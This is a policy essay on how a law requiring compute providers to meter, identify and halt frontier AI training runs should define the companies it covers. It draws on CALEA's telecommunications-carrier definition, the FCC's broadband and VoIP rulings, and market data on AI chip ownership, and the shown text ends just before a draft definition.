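# Which compute providers a capability mandate should cover: drafting the definition, from CALEA's "telecommunications carrier" to AI data centers

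## What the mandate would require and who supplies computing power for frontier training

A capability mandate is a law that requires companies to build and maintain a technical ability, whether or not anyone ever orders them to use it. In AI policy, such a mandate would apply to suppliers of computing power, or "compute". Frontier training, which means training models that are among the most capable of their time, takes so much compute that only large installations can do it. The companies that run those installations are well placed to observe the training and stop it, and a compute mandate would require them to be able to do both.

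If a company rented 20,000 AI chips for ten weeks to train a new model, the mandate would apply to the operator, the company with administrative control of the machines. The operator would have to be able to measure how much computation the job had used, identify the customer, and, on receiving a lawful order, halt that job without stopping others. Usually no order would come, and the customer would notice nothing. If one did, the operator's staff would already have the tools and procedure to carry it out.

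Operators already have much of this in place because they need it for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider distinguish large-scale training from other work and measure the computation it uses. Checking finer details, such as what data went into the model, would require access to the customer's code and data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adds that providers charge by the chip-hour, which can be converted into total operations, and that they can cut off remote access at any time, which nobody can do with a chip already sold. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to know their customers and, according to the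 California Assembly's analysis, to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model.

The older precedent is a U.S. wiretap law, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA. American telephone companies have had to cooperate with lawful wiretaps since 1970, but before CALEA nothing required them to design their networks so that a wiretap would work. The Act imposed that obligation on "telecommunications carriers", a term it defines in detail. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authorization. The Act separately restricts the use of this capability, allowing an interception on the carrier's switching premises to begin only with that authorization and the deliberate action of a carrier employee. It does not let law enforcement agencies dictate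 a particular design. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended coverage to broadband providers that run their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

A compute mandate's effectiveness depends heavily on its coverage clause, which defines the companies it binds. A court might order any operator to stop a job, but an operator that was never required to build the tools may be unable to act quickly or to separate one customer's work from the rest. A developer that wants to avoid oversight can pick such an operator before training begins. The clause also has to cover the right company, because one firm often owns the building used for a training run while others own the chips or manage the customer relationship.

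### What a training run needs and who provides it

Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. It runs on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A single accelerator is far too slow, so engineers divide the job among thousands of them. The chips exchange partial results throughout training, so the links between them matter. According to the California Senate's bill analysis, SB 1047 treated machines as one cluster only if they were connected by data center networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large-scale training still required chips in the same place.

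A training run of 10^26 operations would take 20,000 Nvidia H100s about 73 days, and 100,000 of them about 15, if the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed (an assumption, and real figures vary). A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs of that size. The H100, an accelerator that analysts use as a common yardstick, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates puts the power draw of each H100 at about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking, so the smaller cluster would draw about 29 megawatts. The largest sites now draw far more. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, according to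 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

A job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks is hard for the operator to overlook, but it may be much less visible to the other companies involved. Such a job involves five roles, which may all belong to one company or be split among as many as five. The site owner has the land, building, power supply and cooling. The chip owner has title to the accelerators. The operator assigns machines to accounts and can withdraw them. The holder of the customer contract sends the bills and should know who is paying. The developer designs and trains the model.

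No single role has all the abilities in the example above. The operator can do the metering and halting, while whoever holds the contract can identify the customer. A site owner can cut the electricity to a hall, but that stops everything in it and doesn't reveal what was running there.

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, separate companies fill each role. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, by contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI originally owned the cluster, ran it and trained its own models there. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, became a supplier to a competitor when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighboring Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use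 most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Six types of supplier combine the roles in different ways:

- A hyperscaler is a very large general cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
- A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators. CoreWeave is the largest.
- A colocation facility rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines.
- A reseller sells access to computing capacity that it obtains from another company.
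- A decentralized compute network pools the machines of many independent owners through shared software, often with payment in tokens.
- A self-owned cluster belongs to the company that trains the model, which also runs it.

The table gives the usual pattern for each, and most rows have exceptions.

| Supplier type | Owns the site | Owns the chips | Operates the machines | Holds the customer contract | Develops the model |
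|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Often; leases the rest | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for outside customers | Sometimes |
| Neocloud | Sometimes; often leases | Usually | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Colocation facility | Usually | No | No | Only for space, power and cooling | No |
| Reseller | No | No | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Decentralized network | No; participants may | No; participants do | Participants, through shared software | The network, or nobody identifiable | Sometimes |
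| Self-owned cluster | Usually | Yes | Yes | No outside customer | Yes |

A company can appear in more than one row. For example, Microsoft, a hyperscaler, gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so it acts as a reseller for that capacity.

### How AI computing capacity is divided

There is no public register of accelerators, so every figure for who holds them is an estimate. Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they have sold. It then assigns the chips to owners using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates, the buyers' capital spending and, for SpaceXAI, the capacity of its known data centers. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by rated speed, which corresponds only loosely to real performance.

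Using this method, Epoch AI finds that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta is included for its size, although it has no cloud business. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs, and Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The shares below for CoreWeave and SpaceXAI are Epoch's estimates of their holdings, about 852,000 and 550,000 H100-equivalents, divided by its world total of roughly 20 million. The last row is the remainder.

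| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | about 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 46% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 4% |
| SpaceXAI | about 3% |
| All others | about 17% |

The last row is the least well understood and probably the most troublesome for someone drafting a coverage clause. Epoch thinks that neoclouds, which number at least in the dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips in this row. The row also includes businesses that buy machines for their own use, national laboratories, and chips smuggled into China, which Epoch puts at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Neoclouds are growing fast. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) gives their 2025 revenue as more than $25 billion, with the final quarter up 223% on a year earlier.

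Colocation facilities do not appear in these figures because their operators own no chips. The closest evidence covers all data centers, not only those used for AI. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* attributes 48% of world capacity at the end of 2025 to hyperscale companies, 20% to other customers' colocation space, and 32% to companies' own premises. Hyperscale companies leased a little over two fifths of their share. Together with the other customers' colocation space, this means roughly 40% of all data center capacity was in buildings that the user of the space did not own. *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid*, by the market research firm DC Byte, covers only ten leading hyperscalers and puts about a third of their live capacity, and around 40% of Microsoft's, in colocation facilities. None of these estimates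 lists resellers or decentralized networks separately, so any capacity they sell is either counted under another owner's name or missing from the totals.

The companies that use AI chips also don't always own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025: OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges around the Google and Meta figures are wide because outsiders cannot see how those companies split their machines between AI research and everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, account for almost half of the combined total. A mandate that covered only rented capacity would therefore miss about half of the compute these five developers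 use.

### The two errors a definition can make

A coverage clause based on market share can miss suppliers able to support frontier training, because one run needs so little of the world's AI compute. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the example is about a thousandth of the total. A clause covering the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave would reach three quarters of all AI compute but omit the equivalent of about 250 such clusters, though many of those chips are in installations too small or too scattered to serve as one. Tesla, for example, would be omitted, although it reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025, six times the cluster in the example. It uses them mainly for self-driving software, but a definition based on selling cloud services would exclude it whatever it trained. The same definition would have excluded Colossus 1 while xAI trained there, then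 covered it once Anthropic became a tenant. Heim and colleagues count in-house provision as compute provision so that a company cannot escape a rule by calling its usage internal.

A definition can also be too broad and bind many suppliers that cannot support frontier training. Egan and Heim describe a compute provider as an "entity providing access to computing power and infrastructure". Without the threshold they attach to it, that phrase would cover a university machine room and a small web host. It might also cover the owners of colocation buildings, and Synergy tracks more than 320 companies in that market alone. Each would have to build and maintain controls for jobs it will never host, and collect customer information that no authority needs. The controls would also create a security risk, because an intruder could misuse a system for halting customers' work. Heim and colleagues note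 that compute providers have been victims of successful cyberattacks.

Egan and Heim want a threshold that catches high-risk frontier development while imposing as little as possible on everyone else. Any threshold trades off covering too many companies against covering too few. The burden of needless coverage grows roughly in proportion to the number of companies bound, and a regulator can exempt them later. Omissions can do far more harm than the number of companies left out suggests, because a developer trying to avoid the mandate needs only one adequate supplier outside it.

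## How CALEA decides which companies must comply

In 1994, CALEA's drafters also had to avoid a definition that was too narrow or too broad. Listing the telephone companies of the day would have let criminals evade wiretaps by switching to whatever replaced the telephone, while covering "anyone who carries communications" would have bound the young internet industry, which Congress meant to leave mostly alone. Their definition names the familiar carriers, lets the FCC add services that come to replace the telephone, and excludes some activities.

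### The definition clause by clause

CALEA defines "telecommunications carrier" in section 1001(8) of title 47 of the U.S. Code, in the chapter *Interception of Digital and Other Communications*. The definition starts with anyone engaged in the "transmission or switching" of communications "as a common carrier for hire". Transmission means carrying a signal, and switching means directing it to its destination. A common carrier is a company that offers its service to the public at large.

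The FCC's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999), a policy statement on who counts as a carrier, quotes a list from the congressional record that includes local and long-distance telephone companies, cellular and satellite providers, cable operators, and electric utilities that sell telecommunications to the public. The FBI worried that criminals might seek out companies that serve only particular groups. The FCC answered that a company can be a common carrier without accepting every customer, as long as it offers its services to the general public. A company that carries traffic for a single client under a private contract would probably still fall outside this clause.

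The definition also covers providers of commercial mobile service, mostly cell phone companies. Another statute defines the term as a mobile service that is run for profit, connects to the public telephone network, and is open to the public or a substantial part of it. In 1999 some commenters argued that certain business radio operators should not count, because they served niche markets and had little connection to the telephone network. The FCC replied that any of them selling an interconnected service to the public were carriers, but could apply for relief if compliance proved too expensive.

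The important clause for new technology is the Substantial Replacement Provision (SRP). It allows the FCC to treat a provider of switching or transmission as a telecommunications carrier even if it is not a common carrier. The FCC must first find that the service replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service and that covering the provider is in the public interest.

The information-services exclusion then removes companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", which the Act defines as offering customers a means to create, store, process, retrieve or otherwise use information "via telecommunications". The definition specifically includes file storage, electronic publishing and electronic messaging. Renting out computers to store and process data fits it closely, so CALEA as it stands would be a poor basis for regulating cloud companies. The FCC can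 also exempt whole classes of carriers by rule, after consulting the Attorney General.

Section 1002(b)(2), as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), exempts from the wiretap requirements anything that supports the "transport or switching of communications for private networks", as well as links that only connect one carrier to another. The House of Representatives' report on the bill, which the FCC quoted in 1999, gives office switchboards and networks of bank machines as examples of excluded systems. According to the same report, police with a court order can still wiretap an excluded system, and its owner must cooperate. But the owner has no duty to design the system for wiretapping in advance.

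### Coverage attaches to a service

The SRP makes a company a carrier only "to the extent that" its service meets the test, and the information-services exclusion removes a company only "insofar as" it provides such services. A company can therefore be a carrier for part of its business and not for the rest. Without these phrases, one telephone product could bring a whole conglomerate under the Act, or one website could exempt a telephone company. The table gives examples from the FCC's 1999 statement and its 2005 order on broadband.

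| Company | CALEA covers | CALEA does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband provider | Switching and transmission of customers' traffic | Email storage, web hosting, looking up internet addresses |
| Telephone company with voice mail | Redirecting a call to voice mail | Storing the message |
| Cable operator | Telecommunications for hire | Cable television |
| Two-way radio operator | Push-to-talk sold with a connection to the telephone network | Push-to-talk alone |
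| Reseller | Its own facilities | The facilities of the carrier whose service it resells |

The FCC decided in 1999 that CALEA does not cover equipment used solely for information services, even if a common carrier owns it. Equipment used for both telecommunications and information services is covered, because the police may need access to the telecommunications passing through it. A carrier therefore cannot exempt its switches from the Act by also running an information service on them.

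Resellers generally count as carriers, but the 1999 statement limits their responsibility to their own facilities. A reseller that owns no switches would therefore have little to prepare for a wiretap. The capability still gets built as long as the company whose network the reseller uses is a carrier with its own duty to comply. If that company were exempt, no one would have to build it. The FCC excluded pay telephone providers altogether, reasoning that they lack the information and means to carry out a wiretap, while the carriers that serve them have both.

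### How the FCC added broadband and internet calling

In 1999 the FCC saw no need to use the SRP. In March 2004 the Department of Justice, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned it to declare that CALEA covered broadband and Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP), which carries calls as internet data. The FCC responded in August 2004 with a notice that set out tentative conclusions and asked for comments, rather than a ruling. It acknowledged in the notice that it had never used the SRP or invited comment on its separate parts. The final order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), goes through the SRP's requirements one by one.

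To qualify, a company must provide switching or transmission. The telephone network of 1994 mostly used circuit switching, which reserves a path through the network for each call. The internet divides traffic into packets, and routers forward each one toward its destination. The FCC read "switching" to include routers and other equipment that directs packets, although some commenters argued that Congress in 1994 could not have had routers in mind. The FCC reasoned that it could otherwise hardly ever extend the Act to advanced digital services, which was the purpose of the provision. On this reading the requirement excludes very few companies, since practically every online service depends on routers or servers that direct traffic. Which companies must comply therefore depends mostly on the replacement and public-interest requirements.

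Some commenters wanted the FCC to treat a new service as a replacement for local telephone service only once it was in widespread use. The FCC instead asked whether the service replaces a significant function that an individual subscriber once got from a local telephone line, so the test does not depend on how many customers the service has. The notice had proposed that replacing any portion of the old functionality would be enough, but the order requires a significant function because the statute contains the word "substantial".

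According to the FCC, local telephone service did two things in 1994. It let people call each other, and it was the main, and often the only, way to reach other services such as long distance and the internet. VoIP replaces the calls, and broadband replaces the dial-up connection. If the FCC had counted only the calls, broadband would not have qualified as a replacement, because a broadband line on its own is not a telephone service. Broadband's coverage therefore depended heavily on how the FCC described the old service, and the FCC wrote that description eleven years later, when it was already considering broadband.

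To decide whether coverage served the public interest, the FCC relied mainly on three factors from the House report: competition, the development of new technologies, and public safety and national security. It found that covering every broadband provider would treat rivals alike and stop criminals from moving to less regulated networks. On innovation, it noted that companies had kept building broadband networks in the year since it proposed to cover them, and that many said they already gave the police similar help. This is thin evidence, because a year of growth under a proposed rule shows little about how much a final rule would hinder innovation. The FCC gave the most weight to safety. An agency will rarely find that the public interest weighs against coverage if it starts, as the FCC did, from the view that the wiretap requirements are overwhelmingly important to law enforcement.

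Small companies got little from the public-interest test. In the notice, the FCC had suggested that providers bringing broadband to underserved areas might be exempt, since the burden could discourage them from building. It postponed the question in the order. In a further notice issued alongside the order, it asked how to handle requests for exemption and whether lighter duties might be better than full exemptions for some classes of provider. It added that it had never exempted a class of carriers under the Act. In its second order under the same title (2006), the FCC gave every provider the same deadline, May 14, 2007. It rejected later dates for smaller carriers because it thought staggered dates would draw criminals to the networks with more time. Small companies could limit the cost by using "trusted third parties", service bureaus that run the wiretap systems of several carriers at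 once. The FCC suggested in the 2004 notice that these bureaus might offer economies of scale.

The order covers "facilities-based" broadband providers, which provide service over their own facilities. These may use telephone wires, cable, satellite, radio or power lines. The order also covers VoIP services that are "interconnected", meaning they provide live two-way voice, need a broadband connection and compatible equipment, and let users both call ordinary telephone numbers and receive calls from them.

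### Where the FCC drew the boundaries

The definition of interconnected VoIP replaced an earlier attempt. Law enforcement agencies had asked the FCC to cover "managed" VoIP, in which the provider sets up and mediates the call. In "non-managed" or peer-to-peer VoIP, the users' own devices do this, and the provider serves mainly as a directory. The 2004 notice adopted the distinction, but comments convinced the FCC that nobody could administer it, and even the Department of Justice was open to another approach. Providers manage calls to varying degrees, and an outsider would have to study the software to tell how much. The interconnected VoIP definition is easier to apply because anyone can dial an ordinary telephone number to check whether a service can reach it.

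The clearer test was also narrower in one respect, because a provider that managed every call on its service could avoid CALEA by never connecting to the telephone network. The FCC knew this and asked in its further notice whether any managed services outside the order should be covered. Under the order, once a service is interconnected, CALEA covers all its calls, including those that never touch the telephone network. A provider also cannot avoid CALEA by having another company make the connection.

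Under the order, a cafe that buys broadband for its customers is not a broadband provider, but the company that supplies the cafe is. A wiretap on the supplier's line might catch the traffic of everyone in the cafe without showing who sent what. In effect, the FCC accepted that loss of precision to avoid regulating every cafe that offers Wi-Fi.

The order covers VoIP companies even if they own no transmission lines. The FCC reasoned that they still provide switching, because they use routers or other servers to set up and direct calls. Owning lines does matter for broadband, where the service is carrying traffic.

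One internet call can involve two covered companies. The FCC did not consider this duplication, because each company has information that the other may lack. The broadband provider carries the packets but is unlikely to know about call forwarding, conference calls or speed dialing, which the VoIP company handles. In its 2004 notice, the FCC expected that if both companies could reasonably obtain the same information, both would have to make it available to the police and would cooperate in doing so. By 2006, according to the FCC, commenters generally agreed that different providers held different parts of the information. AI computing has a similar division when one company operates the machines and another knows the customer.

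### The court challenge

Members of the FCC admitted that the order stood on uncertain legal ground. Commissioner Michael Copps had written of the 2004 notice, in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, that there were "less roundabout ways" to reach the same result. InternetNews' *FCC Rings New Round of Regulatory Uncertainty* reported that he later voted for the final order but called the statute "undeniably stretched", and that his colleague Kathleen Abernathy warned that the approach was "not without legal risk".

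The main difficulty came from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines information services almost exactly as CALEA does. The FCC had classified cable broadband as purely an information service under the 1996 act, and the Supreme Court upheld that classification in 2005. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, and several other groups argued that broadband must therefore also be an information service under CALEA, which would exempt it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006).

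Judge David Sentelle's majority opinion applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. According to the majority, the Supreme Court had only found the FCC's reading of the 1996 law reasonable, so the FCC could still read CALEA differently. CALEA exists to help law enforcement, whereas the 1996 law was meant to deregulate. The 1996 law also has no counterpart to CALEA's SRP or its phrase "insofar as". The majority concluded that one service could contain both a telecommunications part, which CALEA covers, and an information part, which it does not. It also noted that the SRP expressly lets the FCC decide whether a service replaces the telephone.

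Judge Harry Edwards, in dissent, relied on the words "via telecommunications" in the definition of an information service, which mean that every such service reaches its users over a telecommunications link. If the FCC can separate that link and regulate it, Edwards argued, the exclusion for information services protects nothing. He called the FCC's reading "utter gobbledygook" and wrote that an agency that wants more power should ask Congress for it. He saw no such problem with VoIP, because it does the same thing as a telephone and the FCC had never classified it as an information service. *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, a CBS News report on the decision, adds that Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, considered the ruling contrary to what Congress had intended.

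On the text alone, Edwards probably had the better argument about broadband. The phrase "insofar as" clearly allows a company to be a carrier for one service and exempt for another, but that does not show that the FCC may split a single service in two. The House report offers the FCC more support, since it treats the transmission of an email as covered and its storage as exempt. But it also lists internet service providers among the companies not subject to CALEA. The FCC took that passage to refer only to the computing functions they add to transmission. The majority did not have to decide which reading was best and did not claim that the FCC's was.

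The universities also objected to how the FCC's order treated their own networks. A footnote in the order excludes private networks for education, libraries and research, but where such a network connects to the internet, the footnote covers "providers of the facilities that support the connection". The universities feared that the word "support" would let the FCC extend the Act throughout a campus. The court replied that the order expressly excluded private networks, and that anyone affected could sue if the FCC ever went further. The decision left open whether the FCC could cover the routers that connect private networks to the internet, which also mattered to businesses with worldwide internal networks. The law firm K&L Gates read the court's reply as a hint that it might reject such an attempt.

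In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court said that earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions remain binding precedent, which probably protects the FCC's coverage of broadband and interconnected VoIP. It also said that Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, with judges enforcing the limits of the grant. The SRP appears to be such a grant, since it depends on what "the Commission finds" about replacement and the public interest.

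No similar language gives the FCC authority over the meaning of "information services". If the FCC tried to add another service today, a court would probably decide whether it was an information service without deferring to the agency. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit appeals court took that approach under the Communications Act, which incorporates the 1996 law, and held that broadband is an information service. CALEA's different wording might lead to another result, but an agency could no longer win merely by showing that its reading was reasonable. A new statute could avoid the problem by stating whether the agency's power to add services overrides the exclusions.

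### How well the definition kept up

Peer-to-peer calling and voice features in messaging programs remained outside CALEA. In 2004 the FCC tentatively reasoned that these services connected only a limited group of users, which made them more like private networks than replacements for the telephone, and that they might be information services. The first reason is weaker now, because some messaging apps have more than a billion users, many of whom use them for calls they would once have made by telephone. Such calls would seem to meet the FCC's own test, which is based on what an individual subscriber replaces. The exclusion for information services is a more lasting obstacle to coverage because it specifically names electronic messaging.

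Attempts to widen the law have failed. The FCC issued a further notice but never adopted a rule covering VoIP that does not connect to the telephone network. In the early 2010s the FBI campaigned for broader legislation, warning that its ability to wiretap was "going dark". The Obama administration considered proposals that would have covered messaging and peer-to-peer services, but Congress passed none of them. The U.S. Code as printed in 2024 lists no amendment to the definition since 1994.

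Even where CALEA's definition could be extended to new services, the process took years. Almost eleven years passed between the Act and the first use of the SRP, and broadband and VoIP companies had until May 2007 to comply, more than three years after the agencies' petition. The original carriers also got more time. Congress gave them four years to build the wiretap capabilities, and the FCC then extended the deadline to June 2000 because the necessary equipment was not available, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

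Part of the delay came from the way the SRP works. The FCC has to make a finding before a new service is covered, but the Act sets no deadline for looking for such services. The FCC did not act until the law enforcement agencies petitioned. They also asked for a procedure to identify future services that the Act should cover. In 2004 the FCC tentatively concluded that this was unnecessary because its coming order would make the rules clear enough.

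## Rewriting the replacement test for computing power

Under CALEA's Substantial Replacement Provision (SRP), whether a company is covered depends on what it does, whether that replaces a substantial part of an older service, and whether covering it is in the public interest. A compute mandate could use the same three-part test to cover new kinds of supplier without naming them in advance, but only the first part is easy to adapt.

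### The activity

The SRP starts with companies that provide switching or transmission. The equivalent for compute is supplying accelerator time on which users run software they choose. The term "accelerator time" excludes storage, ordinary web hosting, and floor space for a customer's own machines. Requiring that users choose the software also excludes chatbots, whose users consume accelerator time but cannot decide what program runs.

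The clause should say "user" because "customer" would leave out a company that runs machines for its own researchers. For the same reason, Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud". The SRP's phrase "to the extent that" is also worth keeping, so that owning one large cluster does not bring a company's unrelated businesses under the mandate.

The statute would also have to define an accelerator, and it could borrow the definition from export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to AI chips that identifies them by their entries in the export-control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce can update the list as chips change, so Congress wouldn't have to describe the hardware. But if Commerce removed a chip from the list to help sales abroad, the mandate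 would no longer cover a data center full of those chips. It would be safer to start from the list and let the regulator add to it.

### The missing baseline

In 1994 the telephone was an obvious point of comparison. Almost every household had one, it did much the same thing for everyone, and the police could already tap it. The D.C. Circuit recalled that eavesdropping had once been as easy as finding the copper wires running into a caller's home. A service that replaced the telephone could take away the government's ability to wiretap, so the SRP preserved that ability.

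Compute has no such baseline. No U.S. law defines a standard computing service, and no U.S. agency has had a general power to measure or halt training, so a new supplier has no such power to undermine. A regulator applying a "replacement" test would therefore have nothing fixed to compare a new service with. The test wouldn't justify the mandate's burden either, because the mandate would create a new ability, and the case for it has to rest on the risks of frontier training. A drafter could consider at least three substitute baselines.

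The baseline closest to CALEA's would be the service that the largest clouds sell when the law passes. Price lists and contracts would document it well. But large clouds rent out single accelerators by the hour as well as whole data halls for months, so even a tiny supplier replaces part of what they sell. The biggest training clusters often run in-house or under private contracts unlike anything on a price list. The regulator would have to decide which part of the clouds' business mattered, possibly years later and with a particular supplier in mind, as the FCC did when it described the old telephone service in 2005.

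A baseline closer to the law's purpose is the ability to support an entire frontier training run. It needs a time limit, because even a small cluster could finish any run eventually. Completing 10^26 operations within 90 days takes about 16,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed. A supplier with 15,000 would fall outside the definition, and a developer could avoid using a covered supplier by renting from two of that size. The developer would not have to link the two sites, because it could do the first long stage of training at one and the later reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives scores, at the other.

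The third candidate test covers any provider able to supply a substantial part of a frontier run. If a quarter counts as substantial, the threshold in the example falls to about 4,000 H100s. A developer trying to finish in 90 days would then need at least five suppliers outside the mandate instead of two, with more contracts to sign and more data to move between sites. The mandate would also bind more companies that never host frontier training, but this test is still the best of the three because the other two either make evasion too easy or cover nearly everyone. The regulator would have to update the size of the reference run as training methods change.

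### What one user gets, or how much of the market a supplier has

For telephones, the FCC looked at what a service replaced for an individual subscriber and ignored how many subscribers it had. Two hypothetical suppliers show why a compute mandate cannot simply copy that reading. One rents 64 H100s to universities and start-ups. The other is a new company that opens with 50,000 H100s and leases them all to one AI developer.

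If the test is applied as the FCC applied it, with the large clouds as the baseline, it covers both the small supplier and the new company. A university renting eight chips from the small supplier gets what it would otherwise have rented from Amazon. But all 64 of the supplier's chips would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations, while the new company's cluster would need about 29 days. CALEA could work without a size floor because a criminal needs only one telephone line, which even the smallest carrier can provide. The danger from compute depends on its quantity, so a functional reading needs a floor.

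A market-share reading excludes both the small supplier and the new company. The new company's 50,000 chips are about a quarter of one percent of the world's AI compute. A 5% threshold would exclude even CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. A much lower threshold might cover the new company at first, but its share would shrink as other companies bought chips, and it could fall outside the mandate without removing any of its own. If the law measured share by revenue, a new supplier would have no share on the day it opened.

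| Test | 64 accelerators, many users | 50,000 accelerators, one user |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces what an individual user gets from a large cloud | Covered | Covered |
| Holds at least 5% of world AI compute | Not covered | Not covered |
| Can supply a quarter of a 10^26 run within 90 days | Not covered | Covered |

Commerce's November rule already defines covered data centers by both what they do and how much compute they provide. Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The rule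 ignores market share, and it adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system, so a company cannot escape the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Companies may still rearrange their business around the threshold, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

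The floor that excludes small suppliers belongs in the functional part of the test. If Congress relied on the public-interest finding to exclude them, the outcome would depend on the regulator's discretion, and the FCC used the same discretion under CALEA to exclude almost nobody.

### An exclusion that would exempt the cloud

CALEA's exclusion for information services would defeat a compute mandate if a drafter copied it. The U.S. Code defines an information service as one that offers a means of storing, processing or retrieving information over a telecommunications link. Training a model in the cloud fits that definition because the customer sends code and data over the internet, the provider's accelerators process them, and the customer retrieves the trained model.

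Splitting a cloud company's service into two parts, as the FCC did with broadband, would not solve the problem, because the mandate would cover the network connection to the data center and exempt the computers inside. The exclusion also applies to the "offering" of a capability, and a company that trains on its own cluster arguably offers nothing to anyone. The mandate could then have the perverse effect of covering self-owned clusters while exempting rented ones.

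Export controls had a similar gap for years. In 2009 Commerce advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore give a foreign company remote use of chips that could not have been shipped to it without a license. The November 2026 rule only narrows that position. A compute statute can avoid the gap by expressly regulating the supply of computing power.

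### Between raw compute and finished models

The mandate still needs its own exclusion because suppliers sell accelerator time in many forms, from bare machines to answers from a finished model. Heim and colleagues include rented infrastructure and platforms flexible enough for customers to define their own use, but exclude access to pre-configured models. The hard cases are services in which the supplier does part of the training for the customer.

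The FCC abandoned its distinction between "managed" and "non-managed" internet calls, which suggests that the test should not depend on how much the supplier manages. Nearly every cloud company schedules jobs and replaces broken machines, and outsiders cannot easily see how much more it does. A better test is whether the user can submit its own training program to run on the supplier's accelerators. An inspector could find out by opening an account or, if the supplier has only one customer, by reading the contract. A supplier that accepted programs only through a web form would still meet the test.

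Fine-tuning services are harder to classify. They train an existing model further, usually with the supplier's own program and the customer's examples. Because the customer does not choose the software, the activity as worded above would exclude them. That is the right result for small jobs. But large-scale reinforcement learning counts as frontier training, and a customer could direct it by providing only the tasks and scoring rules. The clause should therefore include a service that lets the user set the training data or objective, if one user can obtain enough accelerator time for a substantial part of a frontier run.

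| Service | What the user controls | Covered if large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare accelerators | All the software | Yes |
| Managed training cluster | The training program | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service | Data, tasks or scoring rules | Only if one user can direct a substantial part of a frontier run |
| Access to a finished model | Questions and instructions | No |

The exclusion for finished models should apply only to the service, so the machines that run the models stay covered. A cluster that runs a chatbot today could start training next week. The Commerce rule requires a license when a data center's use changes after the original export. That approach suits licensing, but under a capability mandate the tools must be in place before anyone issues an order. A company with a large enough cluster should therefore have to build the tools even while it uses the cluster only to serve its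 own models. A company that only sells access to another company's model would have no such duty.

A definition along these lines might read:

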